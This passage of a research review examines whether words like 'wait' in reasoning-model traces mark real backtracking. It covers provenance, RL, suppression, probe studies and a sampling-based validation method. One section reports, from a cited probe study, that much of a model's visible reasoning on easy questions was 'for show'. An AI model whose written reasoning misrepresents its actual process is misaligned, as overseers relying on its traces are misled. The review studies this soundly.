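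The researchers suspect that the base model already had a latent tendency to write "wait". Qwen3's developers raised the share of reasoning and synthetic text in one stage of pretraining, although they do not say whether that text included reasoning traces. The training recipe also seems to matter. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with their own method, "wait" rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per 1,000 tokens and then fell back to 0.03. The General-Reasoner recipe applied to the larger Qwen3-14B-Base gave only 0.04. Even the exception's rate of 0.29 is low, at about a twelfth of the rate for a typical model fine-tuned on traces.

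The result of 17 out of 18 does not depend much on how the researchers chose the runs. They excluded released models whose published accuracy they could not come close to reproducing, a rule they added after their first tests of models outside the Qwen family. Without that rule, the result is 22 out of 23.

A more serious limitation is that all the models tested had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and their reinforcement learning used English mathematics. DeepSeek-V3-Base is about 20 times larger than the largest of them. DeepSeek also reported that the use of "wait" rose sharply only after step 8,000, whereas the researchers' own runs ended at step 400. Steps in different projects involve different amounts of training, but 400 were probably too few to show what DeepSeek saw.

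R1-Zero could therefore be another exception. DeepSeek found "wait" almost absent early in training, and Liu and colleagues printed an example of it from the base model, so the base model could produce the word but apparently rarely did. None of these studies reports how often DeepSeek-V3-Base writes "wait" per 1,000 tokens. Comparing that rate with R1-Zero's would do much to settle the question for R1-Zero.

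### The seeded marker

If "wait" helps a model reason, reinforcement learning should keep it once the model has learned it. *Inherited, Not Invented* tested this in an experiment that its researchers planned and registered in advance:

1. They took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which almost never writes "wait", and fine-tuned it on 512 correct solutions with sentences that opened with "Wait,".
2. They measured the result. The model now wrote "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens.
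3. They trained it for 400 steps with GRPO, rewarding correct answers.
4. They measured it again.

The word disappeared, with no occurrences in about 3.1 million tokens, although the researchers had predicted it would become more common. Over the same period, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the average response shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767.

The tight limit on response length was clearly not the main reason "wait" disappeared. Almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses had reached the limit of 3,072 tokens and received no reward. Training therefore favoured brevity, and "wait" might have disappeared as responses became shorter. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens. About a fifth of responses still reached the limit. Among those that finished, the frequency of "wait" still fell from 7.45 per 1,000 tokens to less than 0.01, as accuracy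 rose from 43.9% to 68.2%.

GRPO contains no rule about any particular word. "Wait" must have declined because responses that used it scored worse, or because it belonged to a style that scored worse. The second explanation seems likely, because when the researchers replaced "Wait," with "Next," in the 512 solutions, reinforcement learning also removed 88% of the occurrences of "Next,". Without any seeding, the same base model reached about 74% accuracy after the same training, close to the seeded version's 77.6%. Training may have returned the model to its usual way of writing.

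The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can remove a model's previously learned habit of writing "wait" and still improve accuracy. It does not show that reinforcement learning removes useful reflection, because a few hundred examples may have taught the model to write the word without teaching it to check anything. Hwang and colleagues found a similar gap between writing the word and checking in a larger model trained on about 1,000 traces.

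### When reinforcement learning multiplies the word

The released models tell a different story from the seeded one. Where a model already wrote "wait", reinforcement learning often made it more frequent:

| Reinforcement learning on | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B base (RL-Zero) | 5.07 | 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B base (RL-Zero) | 4.95 | 6.62 |
| MiMo-7B after fine-tuning | 3.77 | 6.65 |
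| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.56 | 2.58 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 3.86 | 4.52 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B Think | 4.52 | 4.23 |

Reinforcement learning therefore made "wait" more frequent in several models, though the size of the increase depends on when it is measured. OLMo-3's rate peaked at 17.0 at step 1,900, about 3.5 times its starting rate, and ended at 12.4 in the main series of measurements, about 2.5 times its starting rate. After training, DeepScaleR-1.5B wrote "wait" less often across all responses (4.15, down from 5.04) but more often in responses that finished (4.07, up from 3.65).

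The change in "wait" counts also depends on the training recipe. The researchers trained the OLMo-3 base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which had no penalty for drifting away from the base model. "Wait" fell to 0.81 times its starting rate, whereas it rose to 1.58 times in the developers' own run after the same number of steps. With a small penalty for drift, the result was 0.97 times. The study doesn't identify which difference between the recipes caused this, and each version was run only once.

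OLMo-3, whose training history is known, gives a sense of what a curve of DeepSeek's ten words could look like. Its base model already used those words 13.7 times per 1,000 tokens, and after RL-Zero it used them 25.8 times. By calculation, "wait" accounts for about three-fifths of the increase. A curve that covered only the RL-Zero run would show the words nearly doubling but not the earlier mid-training that had supplied "wait".

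Some of the growth in unadjusted counts may come from the way training treats length. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO, as usually written, divides each response's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in it. Each token therefore gets a weight of

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

where $A_i$ is the response's GRPO score and $|o_i|$ is its length. Take two wrong responses, each with a score of −0.58. If one has 1,000 tokens and the other 4,000, each token in the longer response gets only a quarter of the penalty. The model can lose less per token by being wrong at length. For correct responses the effect is reversed, and short ones get the stronger push.

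When the team removed both this division and GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a small Qwen model stopped lengthening its responses once its reward levelled off, and its incorrect responses became much shorter. Its responses still grew longer while the reward was rising, so the bias explains only part of the growth. Responses also grew longer in *SRPO*, which avoided this bias by weighting tokens equally across responses. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not show the division, so the division's effect on R1-Zero is uncertain.

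A sudden jump in response length can also come from the reward scheme. In the pilot study, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four numbers into an equation that equals a target. The reward was 0 for an answer the program could not read, 0.1 for a readable wrong answer and 1 for a correct one. For the first 88 steps, the model mostly learned to finish in time and format its answer, which cut out long, rambling responses. It then began to get the larger reward by trying more combinations, and its responses suddenly got much longer.

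The base models in the pilot already retried failed attempts, so the dip and surge may not mark the sudden appearance of a new ability, even though it looks like one on a graph. And in Countdown, trying another combination after one fails is closer to a planned search than to reconsidering an earlier step.

Longer responses do not always contain more reflective keywords. During training on 8,000 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses got shorter for about 1,700 updates and then longer, but the number of reflective keywords did not follow the same pattern.

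### Did the behaviour change?

Most zero-RL models almost never write "wait", but they may still reflect, since a model can revise a step without using the word. The provenance study traces only the word, so on its own it cannot show whether reinforcement learning changed how these models check their work.

The best direct evidence that reinforcement learning taught reflection comes from the human panel's labels for OLMo-3. The estimated share of sentences that revise something rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during zero-RL, a much larger increase than in the use of "wait". The sample was small, but even the lower bound of the later estimate is more than three times the base model's figure. If the result holds up, reinforcement learning made revision considerably more common in this model. It cannot have introduced revision, because mid-training had already exposed the model to reasoning traces.

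Evidence from much larger models is harder to interpret. *Inherited, Not Invented* cites *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which reports that self-verification and other behaviours emerged during zero-RL on a trillion-parameter model, a scale the provenance study could not reach. This result supports DeepSeek's original account. But according to the same summary, *Ring-Zero* does not report how often the base model wrote the marker, so training may have created these behaviours or made existing ones easier to see.

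Other work cited there suggests the opposite. Maniparambil and colleagues (2026) compared whole training stages and found that reinforcement learning suppressed exploratory steps, including backtracking. Another study found that changes of direction within a trace did not become more frequent during GRPO training. SimpleRL-Zoo tracked both keywords and judged behaviour and found that they diverged.

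These findings need not contradict each other. A model that seldom checks its work has room to check more, while one trained on long, wandering traces may do better by wandering less. Either change could raise the reward, which depends on the final answer and not on how much reflection came before it.

According to the summary in *Inherited, Not Invented*, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms its base already has, while fine-tuning on traces can install new ones. This could explain why reflection increases even though base models already show it. Several other studies in the same survey found that reinforcement learning sharpens existing abilities, and one found that sampling differently from the base model could match the results of reinforcement learning.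 Another suggests that prolonged training may extend what a model can solve, so it is still unclear whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities.

### Did reflection become more useful?

Reflection in base models often doesn't help. In responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Liu and colleagues found four kinds: reflection that confirmed a correct answer, reflection that corrected a wrong one, reflection that made a correct one wrong, and repeated reflection that never reached a valid answer. In one example, the model had found x = 12 but introduced the wrong value x = 4 when it rechecked its work. They call the unhelpful kinds superficial self-reflection.

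They also counted keywords in responses from the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and found more in incorrect responses than in correct ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model solved only 33% of MATH500 problems with the same prompt template in the team's later tests. If two-thirds of responses are wrong, about two-thirds of the keywords will be in wrong responses even if reflection has no effect.

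The pilot study proposes that reinforcement learning turns superficial reflection into effective reflection. This is the most plausible form of DeepSeek's claim, because the reward favours reflection that leads to a correct answer. The study's evidence is that rewards and retries both rose on Countdown. It does not report how often reflection corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one before and after training, so the proposal remains an interpretation of those trends.

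Liu and colleagues later compared the accuracy of R1-Zero's responses with and without reflection. They took each question on which at least one of eight responses had contained reflection and sampled 100 responses to it. For nearly half of these questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

Comparing responses to the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, which confound many other comparisons. But R1-Zero may reflect more in attempts that have already gone wrong, which would hide a real benefit. On questions that it nearly always answers correctly, reflection can hardly improve accuracy. There is also no equivalent test for DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the results cannot show whether reflection became more useful after training.

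The clearest before-and-after comparison is the planted-error test on OLMo-3, in which "wait" became better at distinguishing faulty steps from sound ones during zero-RL. But the test does not record whether the model then fixed the mistake.

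## Does the reasoning change where a marker appears?

The reasoning often does not change where a marker appears. Many markers introduce a check that leaves the answer unchanged, and models can still revise their work when they are unable to write these words. But backtracking phrases also seem to coincide with real changes in a model's predicted answer.

Answer accuracy is a poor test of a backtracking detector, though it is the easiest thing to compare. Models backtrack when something has gone wrong, so even a word that identified backtracking perfectly could appear mostly in wrong answers.

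### Answers to the same question

R1-Zero's reflective responses were more accurate than its others on slightly more than half of the questions that Liu and colleagues examined. If reflection made no difference, they would be more accurate on about half of the questions by chance, or on fewer because of ties, so the result suggests a small benefit at most.

The comparison is also noisy for any single question. Suppose 10 of a question's 100 responses contain reflection and the true accuracy is 80% with or without reflection. The difference in measured accuracy between the two groups then has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Even if reflection raised accuracy by five points, it would appear to lower accuracy on about a third of such questions.

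Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reflection may also help during training by improving exploration, an effect their comparison does not measure.

### After the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues studied the reflection that models produce after reaching an answer but before finalising it. Across eight reasoning models and five mathematical datasets, this reflection mostly confirmed the first answer and rarely changed it. When they fine-tuned models on traces with different amounts of reflection, more reflection in the training data mainly made the first answer more accurate and did little to help the models correct a wrong one.

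A check may be worth making even if it doesn't change the answer. If a model's first answer is right 90 times in 100, a perfect checker would leave those 90 answers unchanged. To judge whether checking is useful, a researcher needs to know how many of the other 10 answers it corrects and how many right answers it changes to wrong ones.

### Shifts in a million traces

A much larger study by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, followed models through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B separately on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour. They also trained two larger models on mathematics. At each checkpoint, the model answered a fixed set of problems eight times at each of four temperatures, which produced more than a million traces across the study.

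The paper counted a shift only if a trace contained a marker and a judge model found a real change of plan. A shift is therefore backtracking or strategy switching that comes with a marker, and a trace with only unmarked revisions counts as having no shift.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.65% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
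| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.50% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.04% | 28.2% | 45.7% |

Overall, 6.3% of traces contained a shift. By calculation, about 70% of those shifts came from Rush Hour, which made up less than a third of the traces. The model almost never solved these puzzles, so they can't be used to tell whether shifts help.

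Rush Hour also distorts the pooled result for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was right in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of those without. Even if shifts made no difference within any task, pooled accuracy with a shift would have been only about 5.2%, because 83% of this model's shifts occurred in Rush Hour, which it could not solve. The mix of tasks therefore explains about four-fifths of the gap.

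In crosswords, accuracy was higher with a shift, but this result is fragile. The test set has only 130 clues, and the advantage was largest at temperature 0, where 197 traces contained a shift. A model gives nearly the same response every time at that setting, so these may amount to only about 25 distinct traces. At temperature 0.7, accuracy was lower with a shift. Another table in the paper covers the same number of crossword traces but gives a gap of −6.2 points instead of +10.5, and the paper does not explain the difference.

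The study also reports that shifts did not become more frequent with training. This is evidence against a general rule that reinforcement learning produces more of them, but the training lasted only 950 steps and raised the small model's accuracy in mathematics only from 31% to 35%. In DeepSeek's training, the use of "wait" rose sharply only after step 8,000. Qwen2.5 models also seldom start using "wait" during reinforcement learning, and this study would have missed any growth in unmarked revision.

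### What controlling for the problem removes

Difficult problems can produce a large gap in accuracy even if shifts have no effect. In this invented example, a model attempts an easy and a hard problem 100 times each:

| | Attempts with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 2 | 90% | 90% |
| Hard problem | 20 | 10% | 10% |
| Both together | 22 | 17% | 54% |

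Shifts make no difference to the score on either problem alone. They appear to lower it by 37 points when the two problems are combined, because most of the shifts occur on the hard problem.

To reduce this effect, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro fitted a regression with a separate term for each problem, so that it compares attempts at the same problem. The regression also adjusts for temperature.

| Model, on mathematics | Raw gap in accuracy | Gap after controls |
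|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −18.4 points | −8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −37.9 points | −8.3 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B | −17.6 points | −5.3 points |

The controls remove more than half of the gap for the smallest model and over two-thirds for the other two. The 7B model's raw gap is twice the 1.5B model's, but the two gaps do not differ after the controls.

An appendix lists much smaller controlled effects for the 1.5B model at lower temperatures, between 0.3 and 1.1 points in mathematics. These figures are probably mistakes, because each equals the raw gap multiplied by the share of traces with a shift. At a temperature of 0, for example, 23.64 × 0.01866 = 0.44, which is the printed effect.

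A later experiment also suggests that difficulty matters. The models answered each problem a second time after a prompt to reconsider. At a temperature of 0.7, the 7B model's second answer was right 45.1% of the time if its first trace had contained a shift, and 64.7% otherwise. Since the shift was in the first trace, the simplest explanation is that the model found those problems harder. But if the model could see its first attempt, it may also have carried mistakes over.

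Even the controlled gap does not show that shifts do harm. The regression compares attempts at the same problem, but some of those attempts go wrong before any shift occurs. Take another invented case, in which a model attempts one problem 100 times:

- 50 attempts start well. None contains a shift, and all reach the right answer.
- 25 start badly and contain no shift. All of them fail.
- 25 start badly and contain a shift, which rescues 10 of them.

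In this example, every shift gave a 40% chance of success to an attempt that would otherwise have failed. But accuracy is 40% with a shift and 67% without, so shifts appear to lower accuracy by 27 points. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare attempts that shift at a given point with attempts that reach the same point and don't shift.

The prompts in this study probably strengthened the link between shifts and failure. The crossword prompt included an instruction to start again if a check failed, using the words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The mathematics prompt included an instruction to repeat the steps if the model found an error. A model that follows such instructions writes a marker because something has gone wrong.

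The mathematics prompt also set a limit of 750 tokens. A model that abandons its first method has fewer tokens left for the second, so some shifts may have failed only because the model reached the limit.

### Accuracy with the word alone

As a cross-check, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted every trace that contained a listed marker, whether or not the plan changed. For Qwen2.5-1.5B in mathematics, at a temperature of 0.7, accuracy was 26.1% with a marker and 30.1% without, a gap of 4 points. When they also required a judged change of plan, accuracy was 16.2% for traces that met both conditions and 30.1% for the rest, a gap of about 14 points.

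We would expect this if many markers introduce remarks that change nothing. A keyword detector would group traces containing only such remarks with traces containing real shifts, and so understate how strongly shifts are associated with wrong answers.

However, the cross-check does not fit the main results. The word search flagged 1.2% of the mathematics traces, while the main analysis found both a marker and a change of plan in 2.2% at the same temperature. The word search should have flagged at least as many traces, because it did not require a change of plan. The two analyses may have used different samples or word lists, so the contrast between 4 and 14 points is only suggestive.

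### Two rates for DeepSeek-R1

The paper also tested DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, but it gives two different rates for the model's shifts. The main text gives 0.00% to 0.25% of traces, depending on temperature, while a summary table gives 4.96%.

The higher figure is almost certainly right for this experiment. For the four temperatures in the summary, the detailed results list 188, 207, 204 and 194 shifts out of 4,000 traces each, or 793 of 16,000 (4.96%) overall. A rate of 0.25% would be 10 traces in 4,000. The accompanying text also gives rates of 4.70% to 5.17%.

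The low range may be left over from an earlier draft. The main text's range for GPT-4o also doesn't match the detailed results, and the appendix describes DeepSeek-R1's Rush Hour results as unavailable although its table includes them.

Even 4.96% is not a reliable estimate of DeepSeek-R1's usual rate. In this experiment, the model was right in 54.3% of traces without a shift and 20.4% of those with one. DeepSeek reported 97.3% accuracy on the same benchmark, so the prompt, the length limit or the strict answer matching probably lowered the model's score here. DeepSeek's models write markers far more often in longer traces. Zhu and colleagues found at least one marker in almost every response from a small DeepSeek model.

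### Blocking the words

Some researchers prevent the model from writing a marker word, because comparing finished traces cannot separate the word's effect from the circumstances in which the model writes it.

Yu and colleagues tested two small DeepSeek models under three conditions: the models could write freely, a prompt asked them to avoid the 35 listed markers, or they could not write those markers. The table gives the percentage of problems the models solved on the first attempt in each condition.

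| Model and condition | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, no restriction | 28.0 | 7.7 | 15.1 | 78.6 |
| 1.5B, asked to avoid the words | 33.1 | 9.4 | 6.7 | 78.2 |
| 1.5B, words blocked | 28.5 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 75.6 |
| 7B, no restriction | 63.7 | 38.7 | 21.6 | 91.2 |
| 7B, asked to avoid the words | 61.6 | 32.7 | 23.3 | 87.7 |
| 7B, words blocked | 66.0 | 41.5 | 23.4 | 89.5 |

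Blocking the words raised accuracy in five of the eight comparisons and lowered it in three. It helped both models on the two general benchmarks and hurt both on GSM8K. Asking the models to avoid the words lowered accuracy in five of the eight. These results show that the models can often do without the markers, but not that the markers generally do harm.

The length limit complicates the comparison. Yu and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens, and the 7B model solved 21.6% of the AIME problems with no words blocked. Huang, Lin and colleagues tested the same model on the same benchmark in *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression*. It solved 52.2%, and its responses averaged 10,662 tokens. Under the 4,096-token limit, blocking a word could raise accuracy just by shortening a trace enough for the model to finish.

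Some of the AIME figures are also very uncertain. When asked to avoid the words, the 1.5B model solved 6.7% of the problems on the first attempt and 23.3% within two attempts. If the attempts are interchangeable, the second figure should on average be at most twice the first. All of the AIME figures for this condition are multiples of 1/30 after rounding, so they may come from a single run through the 30 problems, in which case 6.7% is only two problems.

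The study emphasizes results from larger numbers of attempts. On BIG-Bench Hard, asking the 1.5B model to avoid the words raised the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 64.5% to 81.3%. Yu and colleagues infer that correct reasoning became easier to reach, but the gain may partly come from more varied answers. Many BIG-Bench Hard tasks offer only a few possible answers, and with four options, random guessing would find the right one within 16 attempts 99% of the time.

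The controls are more informative. Yu and colleagues repeated the test by blocking arbitrary words, such as "near", "value" and "result", and words about as common as the markers. On BIG-Bench Hard, the 7B model scored 66.0% with the markers blocked, 61.5% with the arbitrary words blocked, and 64.9% with the similarly common words blocked. On the first attempt, both models scored higher on all four benchmarks with the markers blocked than with either set of control words blocked. The models evidently depended less on the markers than on ordinary vocabulary.

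However, the list is much broader than most lists of reflection markers. It includes "I", "we", "let", "using" and "assume", which are common in ordinary mathematical writing. The experiment therefore tests a whole conversational style, and its results can't be attributed to "wait" or any other single word.

### Blocking them only when the model seems sure

Huang and colleagues use a more selective method. Whenever the model starts a new paragraph, their program asks it for a tentative final answer in a separate branch, so that the main trace continues undisturbed. It then calculates how certain the model is:

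$$C = 1 - \frac{\bar{H}}{\log |V|}$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy of the tentative answer's tokens, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. If $C$ is above 0.9, the program blocks words such as "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" with probability

$$p = \frac{C - 0.9}{0.1}$$

| Model | Tokens saved | Change in average accuracy |
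|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.1% | −2.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.3% | +0.6 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.4% | +0.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.2% | −3.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 41.9% | −1.6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18.5% | +3.0 points |
| QwQ-32B | 30.5% | +0.6 points |

Much of the text the models would otherwise have written was evidently unnecessary for reaching the right answer. This fits the finding that reflection after a first answer mostly confirms that answer.

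But accuracy fell in some cases, which the averages don't show. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, fell from 71.4% to 64.0%. The certainty score may explain some of this, because it can be high even when the model favors neither of two answers. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens is split evenly between two one-token answers. The entropy is 0.69 and the maximum is about 11.9, so $C$ is 0.94, and the program would block a "Wait" about 42% of the time.

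### Why suppression studies disagree

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025) also favours removing the words, and introduced a method called NoWait to suppress them. According to Yu and colleagues, it found that blocking words such as "wait" and "hmm" shortened the reasoning and kept or improved accuracy. Liu, Shen and colleagues found that blocking low-probability "wait"s had little effect on accuracy.

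Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*. They looked for points in a trace where the model's internal state carried an unusually large amount of information about the correct answer. These points often fell on words such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore". Suppressing these words substantially reduced accuracy, while suppressing other words had little effect.

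Different word lists may explain part of the disagreement. "Therefore" introduces a conclusion and does not normally signal reflection, so removing it as well could interfere with ordinary deduction. The length limit also matters, because shorter reasoning helps when the limit is tight. A method that blocks words only when the model's confidence appears high still allows them when confidence is low.

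None of these accuracy results can validate a keyword detector. If accuracy stays the same without "wait", the word may never have accompanied reflection, the reflection may have been redundant, or the model may have reflected in other words. Someone has to read the traces generated without "wait" to tell which explanation holds.

### Did reflection continue in other words?

Yu and colleagues used a judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, to sort responses by whether they reflected after reaching an answer, along the way, both, or neither.

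Almost all of the 7B model's previously reflective GSM8K responses remained reflective when the program blocked the words, but many became unreflective when the model was prompted to avoid them. The prompt also called for formal, objective language, so it may have changed how the model approached the problem as well as the words it used.

In one response from the blocked condition, the model revises its answer without using the markers. It writes "There must be a mistake in my understanding", rereads the problem, finds that it has left out the sister's apples, and changes its answer from 170 to 350. A reader would easily recognise this revision. DeepSeek's list of ten words would also catch it, because the list includes "mistake", but a search for "wait" would miss it.

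The request to avoid the words did not always work. On MMLU-Pro, it made several common markers, including "wait", more frequent than with no restriction. A researcher who used a prompt to remove reflection and then counted markers could misjudge both the prompt's effect and how much the model reflected.

The amount of reflection may have changed even when the responses remained reflective. The judge labelled whole responses, so a response with one check and a response with ten could get the same label. The labels also don't show whether the model made the same corrections it would have made with "wait" available.

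### Adding "Wait"

Researchers can also add a marker and see what the model does next. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had their models answer each problem twice. For the second attempt, they added the crossword prompt's sentence "Wait, we need to reconsider" and its instruction to think step by step.

| Model and task | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2% | 40.6% | +8.4 points |
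| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 10.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1% | 61.1% | +6.0 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2% | 40.0% | −4.2 points |

For Qwen2.5-1.5B in mathematics, the second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong, a net gain of 27,074 out of 320,000 pairs. But the same sentence made Llama less accurate and barely helped on crosswords.

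The gain was measured against the first attempt, not against a second attempt without the added text. Whether the model could see its earlier work is unclear from the description of the method. If it could, the gain might come from having more room to reason and an earlier attempt to build on. If it could not, the gain must come from the added text, because a plain second attempt would on average be as accurate as the first.

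In either case, "Wait" may not be the part that helped. The added text also includes a statement that the model needs to reconsider and an instruction to think step by step, which can improve reasoning by itself. A follow-up experiment used three other versions, beginning "Hold on", "Actually" and "Wait", but each also includes a statement that the earlier reasoning may be wrong and an instruction to work through it again. To isolate the effect of "Wait", researchers would need to compare results with the full text, the same text without "Wait", "Wait" alone, and no added text.

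The gain was larger when the first attempt showed more uncertainty. In a larger sample of mathematics traces from the 1.5B model, accuracy rose by 15.4 points in the fifth of traces with the highest entropy and by 5.8 points in the rest. Part of this difference could be regression to the mean. The high-entropy group contains some attempts that happened to go badly, and a new attempt at the same problems would tend to go better even without the sentence.

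A regression on the same sample supports this doubt. Entropy no longer clearly predicted success on the second attempt once the regression controlled for the problem and whether the first answer was right. The evidence is mixed, though, because the follow-up at the final checkpoint found a strong relationship, with the odds of success more than doubling for each standard deviation of entropy.

An insertion test can show that a phrase prompts a model to reconsider, but not that the model is reconsidering when it generates the phrase itself. A detector has to work on markers that models generate, and many of these may be only learned imitation.

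### Signs inside the model

If markers express uncertainty, models should write more of them when they are less sure. The entropy measurements by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro only partly support this. With each additional standard deviation of entropy, the odds of a shift roughly doubled in crosswords and rose by a fifth in Rush Hour, but fell by about two-fifths in mathematics. However, these figures use entropy averaged over a whole trace. A model could be very uncertain just before a shift and confident everywhere else, which would barely change the average.

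Experiments that change a model's internal state give stronger evidence of a connection. When Zhang and colleagues altered a small DeepSeek model's activations to make its answers more confident, the model wrote far fewer reflection steps. Its reflection therefore depends partly on something related to confidence and is not just a verbal habit spread evenly through the text.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for changes of mind. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict the model's final answer at different points in the trace. On easy questions, the probes could often identify the answer long before the text revealed it, which means much of the later reasoning was for show. But backtracking and apparent aha moments occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes' predictions changed by a large amount.

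This is some of the best evidence that such passages can reflect a real change, but it concerns whole responses. A trace might contain one large change of expectation and ten "wait"s, only one of them near the change. To estimate a marker's precision, researchers would have to compare the probe's predictions just before and after each use. To estimate its recall, they would also have to look for changes with no marker nearby.

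Backtracking and changes in the expected answer don't always occur together. A model can become more certain of an answer by finishing an ordinary calculation, and it can correct a small slip without changing its expected answer. Probes are therefore a useful second source of evidence, but someone still has to read the trace to check what the model withdrew.

In *Internal States Before Wait Modulate Reasoning Patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied a model's internal state just before it writes "wait". They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with its base model and identified features that made "wait" more or less probable. When they strengthened or weakened individual features, the model started again from the beginning, recalled something it knew, expressed uncertainty or double-checked a step, depending on the feature.

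So the word follows several different internal states, which influence what the model does next. A text search records the same match for all of them. A detector that reads the activations might distinguish a restart from a routine check before the model writes either, but researchers would still need labelled examples to show that it does so reliably.

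## How can a marker count be validated and corrected?

To validate a marker count, people have to label a sample of the text, including passages the detector did not flag, without knowing what the detector reported. Their labels give the detector's error rates, which a short formula can use to convert the count into an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs. The formula works well only if the detector is accurate. Correcting a comparison between checkpoints also requires labelled text from each checkpoint.

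### Drawing and labelling the sample

1. Define the behaviour and the unit in writing. The definition should settle the doubtful cases in advance, such as checks that only confirm and searches that move on to the next candidate.
2. Run every model and checkpoint on the same problems with the same prompt, temperature and length limit.
3. Divide each checkpoint's text into flagged and unflagged units, and draw a random sample from both.
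4. Shuffle the samples together and have readers label them without seeing the checkpoint or the detector's output.
5. Weight each label by the number of units it stands for.
6. Report precision and recall for each model and checkpoint, with intervals.

Studies often skip the unflagged text in step 3. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted only shifts with a listed marker, so their recall of unmarked shifts is zero. Checking the judge only on traces with a marker would not reveal this, however well it agreed with human readers. The study also treated invalid or low-confidence judge outputs as "no shift", which favours precision over recall.

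Readers also need to label the text without seeing the detector's output, which can influence them. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of language models that recommend items missing from a catalogue, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this biases labels towards it. If a judge is wrong about 20% of items and readers accept half of its mistakes, it will appear to be wrong about only 10%. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, an AI agent initially drafted labels for the panel to confirm, but the researchers later ran another audit without suggested answers.

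A reader who sees "Wait" can guess that the detector fired, even if the detector's output is hidden. Researchers can therefore delete opening markers before showing readers the text, as *Inherited, Not Invented* did for its judge model. Readers still need the preceding steps, to know what might have been withdrawn, and enough of the following text to see how a check turned out. At least two people should label each unit separately before discussing it, so that the study can report how often they agreed.

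### Weighting the sample back

Suppose a checkpoint's traces contain 100,000 sentences and the detector flags 8,000 of them. Readers label 200 flagged sentences and 600 unflagged ones.

| | Sentences | Labelled | Found to backtrack | Estimate for all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 200 | 75 | 3,000 |
| Unflagged | 92,000 | 600 | 13 | 1,993 |

Each flagged sentence in the sample stands for 40 sentences, and each unflagged one for about 153. With these weights, the estimated rate of backtracking is 4,993 in 100,000, or 5.0%. Without them it would be 88 in 800, or 11%, because the sample contains a much larger share of flagged sentences than the traces do.

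Precision is 37.5%, with a 95% interval from 31% to 44%. Recall is 3,000 / 4,993, or 60%. The 13 cases among the unflagged sentences could reflect a true share from 1.3% to 3.7%, so recall could be between 47% and 72%, without counting the uncertainty in the flagged group. Reading 800 sentences therefore gives only a moderately good estimate for one checkpoint.

Researchers can improve the estimate of missed revisions by dividing the unflagged text into groups and reading more from the groups where revisions are likely, such as sentences containing a marker from a broader list. They must still sample from every group, because weighting cannot correct for text that had no chance of being selected.

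Many of the revisions may come from one difficult problem, so it is safer to calculate the intervals by resampling whole problems, with all their responses, and recalculating the figures each time. The spread of the results gives the interval.

### The standard correction

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It uses the detector's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity here means recall, not the $d'$ of signal detection theory. Specificity is the share of units without the behaviour that the detector leaves unflagged.

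If the true rate of the behaviour is $\theta$, the detector's flags come from two sources: real cases that it catches, and other units that it flags by mistake. With $\text{Se}$ for sensitivity and $\text{Sp}$ for specificity, the observed rate $p$ is

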